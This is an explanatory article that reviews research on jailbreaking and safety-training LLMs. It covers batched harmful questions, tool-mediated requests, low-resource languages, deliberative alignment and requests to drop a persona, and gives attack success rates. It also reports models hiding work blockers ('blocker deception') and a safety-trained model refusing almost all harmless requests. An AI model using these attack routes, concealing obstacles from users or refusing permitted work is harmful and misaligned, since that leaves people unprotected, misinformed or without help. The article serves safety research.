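Companies sometimes put several questions into one message so they don't have to pay for processing the same instructions each time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that this format can make models answer harmful questions they were trained to refuse. They gave six models harmful questions from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100, first alone and then in a batch with harmless questions. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

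| Model | Harmful question alone | In a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 55% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 | 0% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 53% |

Both columns used the same models and the same undisguised harmful questions. The messages were fairly short, averaging about 900 tokens for Llama. A published attack that relies on long text used about seven times as many tokens on Llama but succeeded less often, at 40%.

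The models apparently encoded the harm, since a simple classifier could detect it in their hidden states at the harmful question. But the signal faded by the end of the message, where the model begins its reply. The researchers also examined four public reward models, which score replies during training. As the batch grew, the scoring advantage of a reply that refused the harmful question over one that answered everything shrank. If the companies' own reward models behave similarly, training on their scores would reinforce refusals less strongly within a batch.

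Kim and colleagues then retrained two of the models on 500 example batches. The table shows the average attack success rate on JailbreakBench with the harmful question in various positions, so the starting rates are lower than in the first table.

| Model | Before retraining | Trained to imitate good replies | Trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.3% | 10.0% | 0.3% |

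The test batches had 12 questions instead of five, and their harmful and harmless questions were of different kinds from those in training. The retrained models still answered harmless batches about as well as before. So a small amount of training fixed the problem, even on batches unlike those in the training data.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models' original weakness came from a poor preference signal rather than a lack of experience with batches. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this. DPO trained the models on bad replies as well as good ones, and Mu and colleagues found that it also helped models follow ordinary prompt rules that didn't involve batches. Kim and colleagues also didn't try attacks designed to get around the retraining.

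External checks had the same weakness. Llama Guard 4 flagged 92% of the harmful questions on their own but 27% of batches of nine. A company whose own software assembles the batches could avoid this by checking each question before combining them.

### Requests made through tools

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, while varying the system prompt, the available tools and the instruction on how to respond. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models.

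| Model | Ordinary conversation | Prompt encourages tool use, but no tools | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

A system prompt that encouraged the model to act as an agent made little difference by itself. Showing the relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even with instructions to reply in words. The drop in refusal rate from ordinary conversation to tool use ranged from 16 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B to 84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

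A language model judged the replies in the two settings without tools, while code checked for calls to the relevant functions in the two settings with visible tools. Under the code check, a model that called the wrong function or gave harmful help only in words wouldn't have counted as complying, so the real fall in refusals could be larger than measured.

When the models used tools, their hidden states still contained clear information about harm, but the models needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused. This resembles a higher refusal criterion more than a loss of discriminability. A safety prompt mostly lowers the criterion, so it might be a good remedy, but a developer can't assume that it will work with tools. Shayegani and colleagues found that a safety prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than Qwen3-VL when the models answered by pointing.

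An automated attack also overcame refusals more often and in fewer steps when the models used tools than when they were in conversation. This comparison included only requests that a model had refused in both settings.

### Languages with less training text

For *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages and tested three small models from 2024. They sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training text is available. With straightforward translations, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the top tier, which includes English and Spanish, and more than 70% in the bottom two.

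The researchers also altered the requests in three other ways, including mixing two languages. In the second tier of languages, which includes Arabic and Korean, the models mostly refused in 75% to 88% of the combinations of language and alteration. This fell to between 31% and 50% in the third tier, which includes Turkish, Hindi and Swahili.

These figures probably overstate the danger, because the researchers counted any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. If a small model misunderstood a request in Yoruba and wrote something useless, that would count as a successful attack.

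For languages in the third tier, a classifier could still detect harmful requests from the models' hidden states, even when the models complied. For Yoruba and Zulu, in the fourth tier, the classifier did little better than guessing in the late layers. A safety prompt that makes a model more likely to refuse might therefore help in Turkish, a third-tier language, but in Yoruba the model may have too little information about harm to decide which requests to refuse.

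### Training a model to reason about written rules

Models may fail on unfamiliar attacks because refusal training teaches them to rely on superficial signs of harm. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports evidence that the models have more safety knowledge than their refusals show. When researchers generated several replies to each request and kept the best, safety improved significantly as the number of replies grew.

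This shows that the models could produce safe replies, but not that they could reliably recognise which ones were safe. If each reply independently had a 20% chance of being safe, at least one of eight would be safe 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), even though most replies would be unsafe. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* proposes training the model to reason about each request using safety guidelines, and reports that this significantly improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

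OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a well-known method of this kind, which the company used to train its o-series reasoning models. The method teaches a model the text of written rules and how to apply them. In earlier methods, developers used such rules to judge a model's answers without showing the model those rules.

OpenAI begins with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful without any safety data. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each request. A second model that has access to the rules filters the results. OpenAI then removes the system prompt from the examples and trains the model on what is left. This amounts to maximising

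Σ log p(rᵢ, yᵢ | xᵢ), where (rᵢ, yᵢ) comes from p(· | s, xᵢ).

Here s is the set of rules, xᵢ a request, rᵢ the reasoning and yᵢ the answer. The rules s help produce the examples but don't appear in the training objective, so the model must learn to recall and apply them without having them in the prompt. In a final stage, the model is trained on more requests, and the second model rewards answers that follow the rules.

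In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes to o1 in a simple letter code, asking for an untraceable way to make payments and avoid the police. The user also tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that only checked for suspicious words might have missed the request because it was encoded.

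In OpenAI's tests, o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. OpenAI also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but gives no figures for this in its announcement.

The comparison used the same tests for every model, but the models came from three companies, and only o1 was trained to reason at length before answering. The results therefore can't show how much of o1's advantage came from learning the rules and how much came from the longer reasoning.

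In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without this training, and he predicts new attacks aimed at the model's reasoning. Reasoning about the rules also helps little if no single request seems to break them. Brown and colleagues often got past o3, a later model in the series, by splitting up harmful questions.

Mowshowitz thinks deliberative alignment works well for making a model follow a fixed set of rules, but that it would be frightening as a company's main alignment method. It doesn't ensure that the rules are right or that the model follows them in the intended spirit. The rules in a prompt can also be wrong. Even if the office assistant had memorized its email ban, it might reason that a calendar invitation isn't an email.

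### A prompt compared with a safety-trained model

In an experiment for CS 2881r, a Harvard course on AI safety, a student compared safety prompts with safety training. The student used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model without much safety training, and RealSafe-R1-8B, which had safety training inspired by deliberative alignment. The student tested each model with no prompt and with every combination of three prompts (a short general instruction, a list of eight principles and a detailed set of rules).

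With suitable prompts, the first model came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate for harmful requests. It also refused about half as many harmless requests as RealSafe on a difficult test and between a fifth and a tenth as many on an easier one. RealSafe had become so cautious that it refused at least 98% of the harmless requests on the difficult test.

The two models were given the same tests but had different base models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and the prompts contained different rules from those in RealSafe's training. Each run used only 50 requests from the difficult harmless set, and the results varied a lot across three runs. The student also didn't test any adaptive attacks. The experiment shows that a prompted model can beat one badly calibrated safety-trained model on ordinary requests, but it doesn't show that prompts beat safety training in general.

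In the DeepSeek model, the short general prompt caused more over-refusal than the detailed ones, perhaps because it left more unspecified. But this pattern did not appear in GPT-4o, so it isn't a reliable reason to prefer detailed prompts.

### The same guidelines in the prompt and in the weights

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wangs behind DART and *Safety Offset Learning*, made a much closer comparison in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*. They showed Qwen3 models a few harmful and harmless requests and had each model write a guideline for telling the two apart. Each model revised its guideline four times after seeing its mistakes, then kept the version that scored best on other requests.

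In one setup, the researchers just put this guideline in the prompt. In the other, they had the model answer requests with the guideline in the prompt, kept the answers that correctly refused or helped, and trained the model to give those answers without the guideline. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses a similar method.

The table shows results on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes. The d′ and c values were calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formulas, with every safe reply to a harmful request counted as a refusal.

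| Model and use of the guideline | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, none | 48.6% | 3.3% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, in the prompt | 95.7% | 3.8% | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained in | 90.0% | 16.7% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, none | 52.4% | 3.8% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, in the prompt | 92.4% | 3.8% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained in | 94.3% | 19.1% | 2.5 | −0.4 |

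Putting the guideline in the prompt made both models far better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on the guideline instead made them about as safe, but they refused four to five times as many harmless requests. Both methods used the same models, guidelines and tests, so this is good evidence that prompting worked better on ordinary examples of the attack the models had written the guideline to address.

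This result is also an exception to Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that prompts mostly move the refusal criterion. Their prompts stated general priorities, while these guidelines explained how to judge one kind of disguised request. The Qwen3 models could also reason about the guidelines before answering.

The guideline's content strongly affected the score. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, wrote a guideline that treated a fictional setting as a reason to answer. With it, the model scored 78%, the average of its safe-handling rate and its rate of answering harmless requests. The model could apply a better guideline than it had written. Its score rose to 93% when the researchers replaced its guideline with the 8B model's, which focused on what the user was asking for.

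Training on more examples caused some of the over-refusal. It made the models handle harmful requests more safely, but they refused many more harmless ones once the training set exceeded 150 to 200 examples of each kind. In one case, the trained 8B model reasoned that it should write a harmless story, then refused anyway. A second stage of training with DPO fixed that case but changed the overall results only slightly.

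Training also helped with an unfamiliar attack. The researchers trained the models only on material derived from WildJailbreak, then tested them on MaliciousEducator, which presents harmful requests as educational. The share handled safely rose from 7% to 78% for the 8B model and from 2% to 87% for the 14B model, with almost no extra refusals of harmless requests. Guidelines in the prompt did better, at 93% and 89%, but the comparison is unfair to training because the models had written those guidelines from examples of MaliciousEducator.

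Wang and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks with about 12 attempts per request. The table shows the attack success rates before and after the first stage of training.

| Model | Attack that searches for a wording around the request | Attack that searches for text to add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76% → 51% | 84% → 58% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% → 28% | 82% → 58% |

Training clearly helped, but the attacks still succeeded 28% to 58% of the time, even with few attempts. The researchers didn't run these attacks on the models with the guideline in the prompt, so neither their study nor the other direct comparisons here show whether the prompt would keep its advantage against an attacker who adapts.

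### When a user asks the model to drop its character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared prompts and training while a user tried to undo them, but they studied personality rather than refusals. They gave three small models 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or subtly malicious. Each character had a description of about ten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

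To train a character, the researchers put a description of it in a larger model's system prompt and had that model answer questions. The small model answered them without the description. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. In a second stage, the small model wrote descriptions of its own character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts.

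They compared this with a system prompt and with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden states as it generates text. Each version answered 500 ordinary prompts with an added instruction to stop role-playing and respond naturally. They used eight such instructions and trained a classifier to identify the character from the reply.

Characters set by system prompts often broke down, and the models went back to sounding like ordinary helpful assistants. Steering maintained the characters much better than prompting did in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but it did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Training gave the best average results across the models. A language model judged the trained versions' replies more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma.

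The second stage of training made the characters more persistent. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was 0.95 for Llama after both stages and 0.79 after the first alone. This test didn't include system prompts.

The experiment used the same base models, characters and main test for both methods, so it is good evidence that trained characters resist this kind of request better than prompted ones. However, the request creates a conflict between the system prompt and the user, and Geng and colleagues found that small models often follow the user in such conflicts. A model strongly trained to prioritize the system prompt might keep its prompted character much better.

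A character is also different from a safety rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system prompt's safety rules would break down as easily as its tone of voice. Llama refused to say where to buy steroids both before and after character training, though each trained version refused in its own style.

Persistence can be a disadvantage. A user may have a good reason to ask a sarcastic assistant for a plain answer, and a developer can remove a prompted character by deleting a few lines from the prompt. The same training also produced a malicious character that gives misleading advice, and such a character should be easy to remove.

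### Using instructions to fix what training missed

Developers can use both prompts and training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. For example, an agent that couldn't find a file might not tell the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

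OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. So instructions can still improve a frontier model's behaviour after extensive training, at least when they address a specific problem. The general safety advice in GuardianAgentBench, by contrast, barely helped the strongest models.

OpenAI didn't compare the instructions with a version of the model trained to report obstacles, so the result doesn't show that instructions work better than training. The instructions protect only the products that include them, so a developer who builds another agent on GPT-6.2 Astra may need to write and test similar ones.

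### A written prompt as evidence of safety

In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, a response to proposals for an AI regulator in the United States, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue against treating a system prompt as proof that a model is safe. A prompt shows what the developer wants but can't establish how the model will behave. Regulators may be tempted to rely on it anyway because it is much easier to read than the model's weights.

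They argue in part that people disagree about what some instructions require. American rules, for example, ask for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", and a developer could copy those words into a prompt. Truth-seeking might mean citing sources, admitting uncertainty or presenting evidence on both sides of a dispute. Even if a regulator defined these terms, the model might not respond to them as defined.

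A company could also write a reassuring prompt and then fine-tune the model to respond to it differently. This can happen by accident. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless maths problems with a safety prompt in every example, the model became less safe with the prompt than without it. Reading the prompt would not have revealed the change, because its text stayed the same.

The same objection applies to the rules companies use in training. OpenAI can publish the policies it teaches its models, but readers still need tests to find out whether the models learned them. Written rules are more useful as a record of what changed and why. Neumann and colleagues recommend that companies keep each version of a prompt, with the reason for every change and evidence of how it affected the model.

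They also want regulators to examine how the whole system behaves in the settings where people use it. The tests should cover attacks, different languages and unnecessary refusals, and companies should repeat them whenever the prompt or its setting changes. Testing one question at a time would miss the failures that Kim and colleagues found in batches of questions.
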